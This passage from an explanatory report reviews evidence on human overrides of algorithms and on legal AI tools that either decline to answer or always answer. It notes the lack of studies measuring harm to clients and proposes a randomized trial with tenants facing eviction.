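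Sargeant and colleagues cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favor advantaged groups. That study was about judges who set bail, so it is more relevant to the reoffending example than to loans. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that a small group of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nobody yet has a good way to identify such people in advance.

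### No measurements of harm to clients

No published study appears to compare outcomes for clients or litigants between legal AI tools that can decline to answer and tools that always answer. Studies of document review count missed documents but don't measure the harm to the client, which may be nothing if a missed email was a duplicate, or the loss of the case if it was key evidence. Charlotin's database records penalties and outcomes only for cases in which something went wrong, so it offers no comparison.

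Randomized trials of legal AI have so far tested students. Midwest Frontier AI describes one, published in April 2026, in which four University of Minnesota law professors tested about 100 law students. Such trials can show whether AI changes the quality of legal work, but not whether a client keeps a home or wins a benefit.

Legal aid organizations could run a more informative trial by randomly assigning tenants facing eviction to a tool that always answers or to the same tool with a rule for passing doubtful questions to a lawyer. They could then check court records to see who was evicted. They should also record how long tenants waited for the lawyer, because an answer that arrives after the deadline for responding to the court may be useless.
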